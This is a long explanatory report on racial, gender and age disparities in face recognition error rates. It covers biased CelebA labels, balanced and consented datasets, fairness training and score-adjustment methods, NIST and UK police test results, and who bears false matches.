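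Park and He also trained a model to predict "Attractive" from only the other 39 labels. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 81% for Liu and colleagues' model, which used the pictures. Together, the other labels evidently predict "Attractive" well, although Böhlen and colleagues had concluded that it was largely independent of them because it did not closely follow any single one. When Park and He trained separate models for women and men, labels for heavier faces lowered women's scores but had little effect on men's, or raised them slightly.

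People labelled pale were also labelled attractive more often than those in the youthful bundle, particularly among men. The audit does not test race, and Park and He say that this result does not establish colourism (a preference for lighter skin) or a difference between racial groups. Most white celebrities lack the pale label, so the result may mainly concern differences among light-skinned people. Flattering studio lights could also make a face look both paler and more attractive.

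### Skin tone and the "Attractive" label

Sattigeri and colleagues provide more direct evidence about skin tone. They looked at one picture of each of CelebA's 10,177 celebrities, assigned the person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and used that type for all their other pictures. They counted the three lightest types as light and the other three as dark. One badly lit photograph could therefore put all of a celebrity's pictures in the wrong group.

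One paper reported that its model had "excellent demographic parity" before the researchers tried to make it fairer, because they defined parity as a small difference in error rates. The term usually means that a model gives each group the favourable label equally often. By that definition, the model had a gap of about 20 percentage points.

The gap of about 18 points in CelebA's own labels doesn't necessarily show a preference for lighter skin, because Sattigeri and colleagues did not adjust for sex or age. The error rates they report imply that about 65% of women's pictures and 25% of men's had the label. If darker-skinned celebrities in CelebA are more often men, that would explain part of the gap. For sex to explain all of it, women would have to appear in about 68% of the lighter-skinned images and 24% of the darker-skinned ones. That seems unlikely, but the paper does not give these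 shares.

A more recent study, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), points to a smaller racial preference. It used three models to score the attractiveness of real photographs and of faces made by 27 image generators. One scoring model was trained on CelebA's labels, and the other two on people's beauty ratings. The table shows how many standard deviations higher white faces scored than Black faces.

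| Source of the model's beauty standard | Real photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA's "Attractive" label | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The model trained on CelebA's labels scored white and Black people almost equally in real photographs. If the annotators had strongly preferred white faces, the model would probably have learned that preference. The gap that Sattigeri and colleagues found may therefore come largely from sex, age or styling. The two results could also differ because Sattigeri and colleagues divided celebrities by skin tone, while most of the real photographs that Alvero and colleagues used were FairFace images of ordinary people.

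### Are the standards Western?

Young adults in China labeled CelebA's pictures, which mostly show Western celebrities. Böhlen and colleagues speculate that the annotators may have absorbed Western ideals of beauty through constant exposure to them. They also wonder whether traditional Chinese face reading, which links features to character and fortune, played a part.

A preference for white faces would not settle the question either. Observers in China scored the faces in SCUT-FBP5500, yet the model trained on those scores favoured white over Black faces more than the CelebA model did. But this is weak evidence about Chinese taste, because the dataset contains only Asian and Caucasian faces, so the model had no ratings of Black faces to learn from.

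It is well established that several of CelebA's labels are matters of opinion, and that "Attractive" is associated with youth and make-up, especially for women. Darker-skinned celebrities also receive that label less often, but how much of this is due to skin tone is unknown. The claim that the labels encode Western beauty standards is inferred from whose pictures are in the dataset. None of these studies compared CelebA labels from annotators in different countries, so they cannot show whether the standard is Western, Chinese or shared by both.

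## What reduces the differences, and at what cost?

Changing how a trained system compares two faces has produced the largest reported reductions in unequal false match rates. With one such method, DenseFace, a model trained on WebFace12M wrongly matched African pairs 1.7 times as often as Caucasian pairs, down from 6.7 times. Balanced datasets and new training methods have usually reduced the differences less, and they sacrifice more accuracy or require more labelling or money. No remedy has made every group's error rates equal, and some have partly moved the inequality from one kind of error to another.

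### Balanced celebrity datasets

Wang and Deng built two training sets with less racial skew. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million images of 28,000 people, with equal numbers from RFW's four groups. BUPT-Globalface has 2 million images of 38,000 people and follows the racial mix of the world's population. They added pictures to those from MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned the additions with software and by hand, and removed everyone who appears in RFW. The two datasets balance race but not gender, age or the kind of photograph, and everyone in them is still a celebrity.

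They then trained the same ArcFace network on each dataset and tested it on RFW.

| Training data | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalface | 97.37% | 95.68% | 94.55% | 93.87% | 95.37% |
| Balancedface | 96.18% | 94.67% | 93.72% | 93.98% | 94.64% |

The accuracy gap between Caucasians and Africans was 3.5 percentage points with Globalface and 2.2 with Balancedface, but it narrowed almost entirely because accuracy for Caucasians fell. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for Africans and fell by about one point each for Indians and Asians. Balancedface has a quarter fewer people, which probably explains some of the loss. Balanced datasets tend to be small because the scarcest group limits how many people developers can include from every other group.

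Choosing a balanced dataset loses more accuracy when the alternative is a very large dataset. In the comparison by Bultygov and colleagues, the weakest of the four models trained on large skewed datasets was more accurate for every RFW group than the best of the nine trained on Balancedface. A developer who switched from one of those large datasets to Balancedface would probably make recognition worse for every group, including Africans, at least on this test, which gives each group its own threshold.

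FairFace balances seven racial groups and mostly avoids celebrities. Men make up 53% of its training images, according to Dong and colleagues. Developers can use it to train attribute models, but not to train recognition models to tell people apart, because its images aren't labeled by identity.

### Photographs taken with consent

Nobody asked the people in these datasets for permission. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that collecting pictures from the web without consent can break privacy and copyright law. They introduce an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in 2025.

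*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people. The participants signed consent forms, sent in their own photographs and received at least the minimum wage of the country where they live. They also stated their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody guessed these from a picture. They come from over 80 countries and areas, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*.

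Collecting images this way takes a lot of work. Sony considered ten suppliers, tested six and hired four. The project employed 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers, or about one worker for every 21 images. Nature Asia's *人工知能:より公平な人間画像データセットを目指して* (2025) reports that making the dataset was difficult and expensive.

FHIBE is free to use for testing, but Sony forbids developers to train models on it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. It would be too small to train a recognition model anyway, since WebFace4M has about 100 times as many people.

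Sony's dataset is also small for some tests. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, which would mean about 206 images in each. Comparing the images within one combination with each other gives about 21,000 pairs. A false match rate of 0.1% would produce about 21 false matches, enough to reveal a large difference between groups. At one in a million, the rate that matters at borders, most combinations would have no false matches.

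Asking for consent also affects who takes part. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, so the dataset has no children and few people who speak no English. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions and of four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington), probably for legal reasons. The resulting dataset has too many people of African and Asian ancestry and too few with lighter skin, the opposite of the skew in celebrity datasets. But a dataset of English speakers may still be more Western than its range of ancestries suggests.

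Developers still need something like it. Alice Xiang, who led the project, says that without ethically collected data "the basic first step of checking for bias is difficult". According to Sony AI, some developers have responded by not checking.

### Synthetic faces as training data

Synthetic faces do not require anyone's consent, because the people shown do not exist, and a developer can generate as many as needed for each group. But image generators learn from real photographs and tend to reproduce the mix of people in them.

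*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2024) compared three synthetic datasets with the real pictures used to train their generators. It estimated ethnicity with software that was right for about 91% of test images. By this estimate, CASIA-WebFace was 80.5% Caucasian, and SFace-60, the synthetic dataset derived from it, was 80.2%. FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits, was 66.9% Caucasian, and the two synthetic datasets derived from it were 69.6% and 71.4%.

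Image generators trained on CelebA closely reproduce how common each attribute is in the dataset. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained several generators and measured how often each attribute appeared in their pictures. For clear-cut attributes, the shares differed from those in CelebA by as little as 0.7 percentage points on average. For attributes that are a matter of degree, the average difference was at least 3.3 points. This was partly due to the classifier that labelled the pictures, because many faces lie close to its dividing line for these attributes.

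Huber and colleagues also tested recognition models trained on the synthetic faces. These are the results on RFW:

| Training data | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 92.5% | 88.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| SFace-60 | 90.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| Syn_10k_50 | 70.1% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| USynthFace-400k | 72.4% | 69.1% | 67.7% | 60.3% |

Accuracy fell for every group, and the gap between Caucasians and Africans grew from 7 percentage points to 10–12. The SFace-60 model did best, but it was also trained to imitate a model trained on CASIA-WebFace, so it may have picked up some of that model's bias directly.

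Huber and colleagues note that the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's was lower for models trained on synthetic faces, and suggest that less consistent synthetic identities may reduce bias. A simpler explanation is that the two weakest models had such high error rates on every group that no group's rate could be several times another's. Newer generators produce more realistic and varied faces, so the overall loss of accuracy is likely to be smaller now.

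A developer can also use a generator to produce faces from particular groups instead of its usual mixture. Geradts did this for 18 ancestry groups, but the generator produced more near-duplicates for some groups than for others. In total, 70% of the West African candidates were rejected as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. At those rates, it takes about 330 attempts to get 100 usable West African faces and 135 to get 100 Northern European ones.

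Some of that difference may come from the filter rather than the generator. Geradts rejected a candidate if an ArcFace model scored its similarity to another artificial person at 0.5 or higher, and such models tend to rate African faces as more alike. A second generator's results were more even across groups, but all its faces were more alike, and 40% of its people were near-duplicates. A dataset can therefore have equal numbers of artificial people from each group and still have less variety in some groups.

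An older approach alters real photographs. Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation*, used a generator to give each person in a small training set three extra versions, one for each of the other racial groups. All versions were labelled as the same person, so the recognition network had to learn features that do not depend on apparent race. They report better recognition of minority groups and smaller differences between groups. The method assumes that a person remains recognisable after the change, and how the generator depicts each group still depends on the photographs it was trained on.

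### Training the network to separate similar faces

Developers can instead keep the photographs and change the training. Wang and Deng gave each non-Caucasian group its own margin, the extra distance that ArcFace requires between people. Software raised a group's margin if its faces were more crowded than Caucasian faces. With Balancedface, this raised accuracy for Asians and Africans by about one percentage point each, and no group lost accuracy.

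Linghu and colleagues published a newer method in August 2026. They reasoned that ArcFace pushes each image away from the centres of other people, whereas a system in use compares one image with another. False matches come from the few pairs of strangers who look most alike, so their method concentrates on those pairs. It works as follows:

1. Each training batch of 256 images includes several pictures of the same person from every racial group.
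2. The network calculates the usual ArcFace loss for each image.
3. For each image, the method finds the ten most similar pictures of other people from the same racial group.
4. It calculates a second loss, which is low if the image is much closer to other pictures of the same person than to those ten.
5. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

If the batch contains just one other picture of the same person, the second loss is:

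loss = −log [ P / (P + N) ]

P = exp(s · similarity to the other picture of the same person)

N = the sum, over the ten pictures of other people, of exp(s · similarity to that picture)

The scaling factor s is 64, as in ArcFace, so a stranger with a similarity of 0.3 adds about 600 times as much to N as one with a similarity of 0.2. Training therefore works mainly on the closest lookalikes. If the dataset is unbalanced, each image also gets a weight that makes all groups count equally. In a dataset with four groups, for example, images from a group that makes up 10% of the total get a weight of 2.5.

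Linghu and colleagues trained networks on Balancedface with and without the second loss. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequal the groups' false match rates are at one threshold, from 0 (equal) to 1.

| Network | Test set | Same-person pairs recognised, ArcFace alone | Same-person pairs recognised, both losses | Gini coefficient, ArcFace alone | Gini coefficient, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
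| 50 layers | RFW | 74.1% | 74.7% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 50 layers | BFW | 76.6% | 77.4% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 50 layers | VGGFace2 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 100 layers | RFW | 75.4% | 75.8% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 100 layers | BFW | 78.0% | 79.9% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 100 layers | VGGFace2 | 87.9% | 88.0% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The reduction in inequality is probably real but small. Inequality fell in all six comparisons without any loss of accuracy, and false non-matches also became slightly more equal. But the largest improvements come from the less reliable tests. The RFW coefficients seem to depend on about 11 false matches, so a single false match could account for the fall from 0.64 to 0.58. On VGGFace2, the most reliable of the three tests, the coefficients fell by only 3% and 8%.

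The second loss adds less than 1% to training time and nothing afterwards, but it requires a racial label for every person in the training set. WebFace260M would give higher accuracy but has no reliable racial labels, so Linghu and colleagues used the BUPT datasets instead. They suggest adding labels with software, but race classifiers often label the same face differently, and the labels would record the race of millions of people who never agreed to be in the dataset.

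Other training methods can lower accuracy in a way that is visible only on another test. In Linghu and colleagues' experiments, MixFairFace reduced the 100-layer network's coefficient on RFW from 0.88 to 0.58. But on IJB-C, the network recognised 80.6% of same-person pairs with MixFairFace, compared with 91.7% with ArcFace alone.

### Balancing a gender classifier's guesses

Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a gender classifier without using any correct labels for the new pictures. Their starting point was the classifier that had mistaken about half of the women in their mostly East Asian test set for men. Their method, pseudo-balancing, has four steps:

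1. The classifier labels FairFace's pictures as male or female, ignoring FairFace's own labels.
2. The method keeps only the pictures on which the classifier is at least 90% confident.
3. It selects equal numbers of supposed men and supposed women at random.
4. The classifier trains on heavily altered copies of those pictures, and the process starts again.

Without the third step, a classifier that mistakes many women for men would train mostly on supposed men, and its bias could get worse.

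| Method | Men | Women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% |
| Training on its own guesses, unbalanced | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| Pseudo-balancing, fixed confidence level | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Pseudo-balancing, adjustable confidence level | 89.6% | 77.1% | 83.4% |
| Training on FairFace's own labels | 95.4% | 79.7% | 87.5% |

With the fixed confidence level, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 49 percentage points to five, but the error rate for men rose from 2% to 18%. On the 2,504 test faces, the classifier labelled about 360 more women correctly and about 195 fewer men. The version with an adjustable confidence level has a larger gap but is clearly better, because it is seven percentage points more accurate for men and practically as accurate for women.

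Pseudo-balancing can also make a classifier less accurate. When Dong and colleagues replaced FairFace's full set of pictures with only its East Asian women, the method reduced accuracy for women to 44.1%, while training without the balancing step raised it to 74.6%. This is probably because every male label the classifier assigned was wrong, and balancing made the mislabelled pictures half of the training data.

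Pseudo-balancing works only if the pictures already include similar numbers of men and women. FairFace's pictures do because Kärkkäinen and Joo paid people to label them. The classifier was not given those labels, but it benefited from the balance they made possible, and using the labels directly gave better results for both sexes.

### DenseFace

A correction at the matching stage leaves the network as it is and changes only how the system scores a pair of faces. DenseFace, which Bultygov and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the local density around each face. Unlike separate thresholds for each group, it does not require the operator to know anyone's race. It works as follows:

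1. The developer builds a reference set of celebrities, balanced by race and gender. Software assigns the groups once, in advance.
2. The recognition network turns the two pictures into embeddings, as usual.
3. For each picture, the system calculates the local density, κ, from the 128 most similar people in the reference set.
4. The system combines the two embeddings and the two densities into an adjusted score, and compares that with a single threshold for everyone.

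The adjusted score treats each face as a cloud of possible embeddings instead of a single point. The higher the local density, the narrower the cloud. The score measures how well the two clouds overlap:

S = log C(κ₁) + log C(κ₂) − log C(‖κ₁z₁ + κ₂z₂‖)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the embeddings, ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector, and C(κ) is the factor that makes a cloud's total probability equal 1. Two narrow clouds overlap less than two wide ones at the same distance, so faces in a crowded region need a higher similarity to count as a match.

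For example, suppose the density is 3,500 around both faces in one pair and 4,000 around both faces in another. A similarity of 0.30 in the first pair gives about the same adjusted score as 0.37 in the second. A single threshold for the adjusted score therefore acts as a stricter similarity threshold for faces in denser regions.

The table gives each group's false match rate as a multiple of the Caucasian rate, at one threshold.

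| Model and test | African, before | African, after | Asian, before | Asian, after | Indian, before | Indian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace12M, 100 layers, RFW | 6.66 | 1.71 | 4.77 | 1.19 | 5.44 | 1.36 |
| WebFace4M, 50 layers, RFW | 7.67 | 1.10 | 5.84 | 0.63 | 5.62 | 0.73 |
| Glint360K, 50 layers, RFW | 8.82 | 0.91 | 7.69 | 0.43 | 5.96 | 0.62 |
| MS1MV2, 100 layers, RB-WebFace | 2.86 | 1.39 | 5.34 | 3.07 | 4.74 | 1.75 |

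With DenseFace, the WebFace12M model would produce about 86,000 false matches among RFW's African pairs, roughly a quarter as many as before. DenseFace also helped after balanced training, lowering the African ratio of a model trained on Balancedface from about 6 to 1.4.

Some corrections overshoot. With the Glint360K model, Caucasians ended up with more than twice as many false matches as Asians. The size of the correction depends heavily on the number of neighbours. For the same model, the African ratio was 0.03 with ten neighbours, 0.91 with 128 and 4.89 with 1,024. Bultygov and colleagues compared these settings on RFW, so their RFW results may be better than an operator would get elsewhere. On RB-WebFace, the MS1MV2 model still had three times as many false matches for Asians as for Caucasians.

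DenseFace hardly changed overall accuracy. When Bultygov and colleagues pooled all of RFW's groups and allowed one false match per million pairs, the WebFace12M model recognised 95.3% of same-person pairs with DenseFace and 94.7% without it. Calculating densities from the reference set makes processing a picture almost six times slower, but the team also trained a small network to estimate the density directly. This network adds less than 2% to the processing time and lowers the African ratio further, to 1.38. Each comparison still takes about 1.5 times as long as it does without DenseFace, which matters when a system searches a gallery of millions.

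DenseFace leaves a less visible gap in false non-matches. With a separate threshold for each group, set for a false match rate of 0.01%, the WebFace12M model with DenseFace missed 0.5% of Caucasian same-person pairs and 2.1% of Asian pairs, almost the same as without it. DenseFace can make a shared threshold behave more like separate ones, but it does not help the network recognise two pictures of the same Asian person.

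The reference set consists of celebrities and probably contains few small children, so DenseFace may underestimate how crowded children's faces are and correct their scores too little. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Score normalisation

Geradts tested an older and simpler correction, score normalisation. The system compares the face in question with 600 artificial faces of mixed origin, takes the 100 highest similarity scores, and calculates their mean and standard deviation. It expresses the original comparison's score as the number of standard deviations above that mean. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a similarity of 0.45 becomes 5 if the mean is 0.20, but 3.4 if the mean is 0.28. Like DenseFace, the method doesn't require information about anyone's race.

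On the simulated surveillance video, normalisation reduced the ratio of the highest group's false match rate to the lowest group's from 33 to 12. It also made the systems more accurate, cutting false non-matches from 53% to 30%. On FairFace pictures degraded to surveillance quality, the ratio fell from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3, depending on the system. On RFW, a plain version of normalisation that uses all 600 faces roughly halved the ratio but left it between 4 and 9.

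The version with the 100 highest scores slightly increased the difference between women and men on BFW. It also performed badly when Geradts applied it to real surveillance pictures of 130 people, using likelihood ratios calibrated on artificial faces. Between 4% and 7% of the different-person pairs received a likelihood ratio above 1, which wrongly points towards a match, compared with 0.5% for the plain version. A laboratory that chose the version with the smallest group differences on FairFace could therefore produce more misleading evidence in court.

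These results are not directly comparable with those of DenseFace, because the models, thresholds and reference faces differed. Bultygov and colleagues did compare DenseFace with another form of score normalisation on the WebFace12M model. The other method reduced the African ratio from 6.66 to 4.03, and DenseFace reduced it to 1.71. But they had built the other method themselves from its published description and had tuned DenseFace on RFW.

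### The surveillance objection

Some critics of face recognition object to the goal of equal accuracy, arguing that a system which recognises minorities as well as everyone else is a better tool for watching them. Megvii and SenseTime, for example, supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities keep the mostly Muslim Uyghurs under intense surveillance. More accurate recognition of Uyghur faces would probably not have made Uyghurs safer.

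An improvement can help or harm a group, depending partly on which errors it reduces. A false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion, so fewer false matches protect members of the group. Fewer false non-matches make people easier to track. In Geradts's video test, normalisation reduced both kinds of error. An operator can also move the threshold to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so the choice of method does not determine how the system will be used.

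Even equal error rates would not spread false matches equally. Wang and Deng cite an investigation of 100 US police departments which found that police are more likely to stop African Americans. If police run three times as many searches on one group as on another of the same size, with the same error rate per search, the first group will have three times as many false matches.

Leaving the errors in place is a poor form of protection, because the police keep using the system and innocent members of the same minorities suffer the consequences. The critics' stronger, political point is that unequal error rates are one of the most persuasive public arguments for restricting face recognition, and a technical correction would weaken that argument without limiting what the police may do with the system.

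## How much of this reaches the systems that people meet?

Independent tests have found that commercial face recognition systems also make false matches much more often for some groups than for others. People outside the companies can't tell how much celebrity photographs contribute to this, because companies rarely publish their training data. A product could have been trained on a celebrity dataset, licensed photographs, customers' pictures or a mixture.

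Yucer and colleagues list policing, airport screening, employment decisions and credit reporting among the uses of face recognition, so these errors can affect people who never chose to use the technology.

### What is known about the training data

The best public evidence is about research rather than products. Several companies used MS-Celeb-1M in research, but that does not show that they sold models trained on it. A small company could also have built a product on a free model trained on the same data without its customers knowing.

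Independent tests do not reveal the training data either. In *Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?*, a talk given in June 2026, Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes its tests as "black box". Developers send NIST a finished program, and NIST runs it on photographs it keeps private. The results show which errors the program makes but not what data it was trained on.

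NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) attributes unequal false matches partly to developers not training on diverse data and not training their algorithms to equalise the errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives under-representation in the training data only as a possible cause.

These are informed judgements, but NIST has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of training data in commercial products. Even if the judgements are right, celebrity datasets may not be the cause, because a company that trained only on passport photographs from one country could have the same problem.

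### Current differences in NIST's tests

NIST tests searches against a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. The gallery has eight groups, the men and women of East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe, with country of birth used as a proxy for ethnicity. NIST then searches for people who are not in the gallery. The false alarm rate is the share of these searches in which the algorithm returns somebody anyway. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that this rate is 0.2% for East European women.

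In one of NIST's examples, about 40% of searches for East Asian women returned the wrong person, about 200 times the rate for the comparison group. In another comparison, the rate for West African women was 19 times that for East European women. But NIST also reports an algorithm for which no group's rate was more than three times that for East European women.

These ratios depend partly on the size of each group in the gallery, because a larger group gives the algorithm more chances to find a lookalike. The gallery contains about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. Dividing each rate by the size of the group reduces the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60, but raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50.

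NIST also compares photographs in pairs, which avoids this problem. Grother presents the results for an algorithm that Innovatrics, a Slovak company, released in March 2023. The table gives the false match rate for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country, with one threshold for everyone.

| Country of birth | False match rate, men aged 20–35 |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
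| China | 1 in 3,900 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The differences grow when women and other ages are included. For Nigerian women over 65, the algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 72, more than 200 times the rate for young Polish men in the same chart. For Kenyan women aged 20 or under, it wrongly matched about one in 200. The photographs were good frontal portraits, so poor lighting or blur is unlikely to be the main explanation.

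In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), false positive rates differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, and for some algorithms they still do. NIST writes that some developers have since addressed the problem, but that leading algorithms generally still make more errors on some groups than on others. False non-match rates differ much less between groups.

IDEMIA, a French company, is among the developers that report more equal results. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the company announced near-identical false match rates across groups in a NIST test in 2022. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports first place in most of NIST's search tests and a "top tier" result for equality of false alarms. These are the company's own summaries, and a high ranking does not show how large the remaining differences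 are. Still, the results suggest that a developer can make errors more equal without giving up accuracy.

### The British police database

British police use a search algorithm made by the German company Cognitec to look for suspects in the Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), gives the most detailed public results for a police system in use. NPL used pictures of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. It mixed them with about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

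When the volunteer was in the gallery and NPL set no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The inequality appeared when NPL searched for volunteers who were not in the gallery. For each threshold, the table shows how often the algorithm returned a wrong person and, in the second column, how often it found a volunteer who was in the gallery.

| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
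|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false alarm rates were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people is almost 140 times the rate for white people, but that ratio is very uncertain because the white rate seems to come from a single false alarm. At 0.70, where the results are more reliable, Black people had about four times as many false alarms as white people, and Black women had more than eight times as many as white men.

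At the strict threshold of 0.90, there were no false alarms in this test, but the algorithm found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the gallery, compared with 91% of white and 98% of Asian volunteers. Among Black men it found 83%. Police using such a strict threshold would therefore miss more of the people they were looking for than with a looser one, and would miss people from some groups more often than others.

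False alarms may be more common in real searches because, with many algorithms, a larger gallery produces more false alarms at the same threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the police database contains more than 19 million custody photographs, about 100 times as many as NPL's gallery. Police run an estimated 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

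Wilding and Boffey also report that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

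According to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and would test it in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate to review the use of face recognition. The Home Office has chosen an IDEMIA algorithm for its new national face-matching service.

A finding of "no statistically significant bias" can mean little if the threshold is strict or the test is small. NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups in the Cognitec algorithm's false alarms at a threshold of 0.85, and no false alarms at 0.90. At 0.80, the same algorithm's false alarms were very unequal across groups. A useful comparison of the old and new algorithms would give each group's error rates at the threshold police use.

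### Who bears each error

A false match can harm the person in the picture, someone in the gallery or the organisation that relies on the result. NIST examines several uses of face recognition, and NPL covers another, police searches.

| Use | Result of a false match | Result of a false non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a pharmacist's identity before dispensing drugs | Somebody may obtain drugs by fraud | The pharmacist is delayed |
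| Boarding an aircraft without papers | The wrong traveller may board | Staff must check the passenger's documents |
| Watching for banned people at a stadium | Security staff may stop an innocent visitor | A banned person may get in |
| Searching for a suspect after a crime | Somebody in the database may become a suspect | Police may miss the offender |

False non-matches matter most when people have no other way to prove who they are. If a benefits office or bank offers only an automatic face check, a failed match can lock somebody out. If staff can check a document instead, the failed match may delay them by only a few minutes.

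In a police search, the risk of a false match falls on people in the database, usually those of the same race and sex as the unknown person in the crime picture. A false match does not directly affect the person in the picture. NPL estimated who the algorithm would wrongly rank first if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. These are the results at a threshold of 0.70.

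| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false matches is about nine times their share of arrests. But NPL's gallery had equal numbers from all six groups. If the real database resembles the arrest figures, it contains far more white men and fewer Black women than NPL's gallery, so a search would produce more false matches for white men and fewer for Black women than this estimate.

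NIST gives a simple way to combine these effects:

false alarms ≈ number of searches × false match rate × number of people in the gallery

The calculation must be done separately for each group. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 for pairs of women and one in 10 million for pairs of men, and the algorithm never confuses a woman with a man. A thousand searches for women then give about 200 false alarms and a thousand searches for men give about eight, so women receive 96% of the false alarms although they are a fifth of the gallery.

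The formula assumes that the algorithm compares the picture with every face in the gallery separately. Some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or skip most of the comparisons, so their false alarm rate can stay almost constant as the gallery grows. A test on pairs of photographs predicts poorly how those algorithms will behave in a search.

### Wrongful arrests and shop surveillance

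Police wrongly arrested two Black men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, after face searches suggested them as suspects. Grother treats the algorithm and its human reviewers as one system, whose false alarm rate depends on both.

Many police face recognition searches return a fixed number of candidates, however low their similarity scores are. If the offender is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however good the algorithm is. An officer who treats the first candidate as an identification has misunderstood the result. Officers need other evidence, such as where the person was at the time, to rule candidates out.

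Human review catches only some of the mistakes. In results Grother presents, people who reviewed lists of eight candidates chose an innocent person 28% of the time when the right person was not on the list. He adds that people compare faces less well when they are tired, hurried or untrained, or when they are looking at a group they seldom see. An officer may therefore be worst at checking candidates from the same groups for which the algorithm makes the most false matches.

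The two arrests do not show that unequal error rates were to blame, because any algorithm can make a false match for anyone. To compare error rates, researchers would need to know how many searches police ran for each group and how many led officers to the wrong person. To connect the arrests with celebrity photographs, they would also need to know what data the algorithms were trained on.

Live surveillance leaves less time for review, because staff who receive an alert have to decide what to do while the customer is still in the shop. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after finding that its system had generated "thousands of false-positive matches".

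In Grother's example, a casino watches for 500 known cheats, 10,000 people visit in a day, and the false match rate is one in a million. The system would produce about five false alerts a day. If the rate were ten times as high for one group, and all the visitors and cheats belonged to that group, it would produce about 50. The developer is responsible for the difference in error rates, but the casino chooses the watchlist, the threshold and what its staff do after an alert.

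### Forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories increasingly use automatic face recognition to compare suspects with surveillance pictures, according to Geradts, who has worked on such cases for more than 30 years. The commercial system he tested is used in forensic practice, but he does not report any laboratory using the open models in real cases.

The comparison is still informative, because the commercial system and the open models had trouble with mostly the same groups. Perhaps the commercial system learned from similar celebrity photographs or other pictures with a similar skew. But the artificial test faces could also have produced part of the shared pattern.

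On real FairFace photographs, the commercial system made 2.5 times as many false matches for women as for men. For people aged 50 and over, its false match rate was 2.6 times the average. A laboratory that checked only for racial differences would miss both of these disparities.

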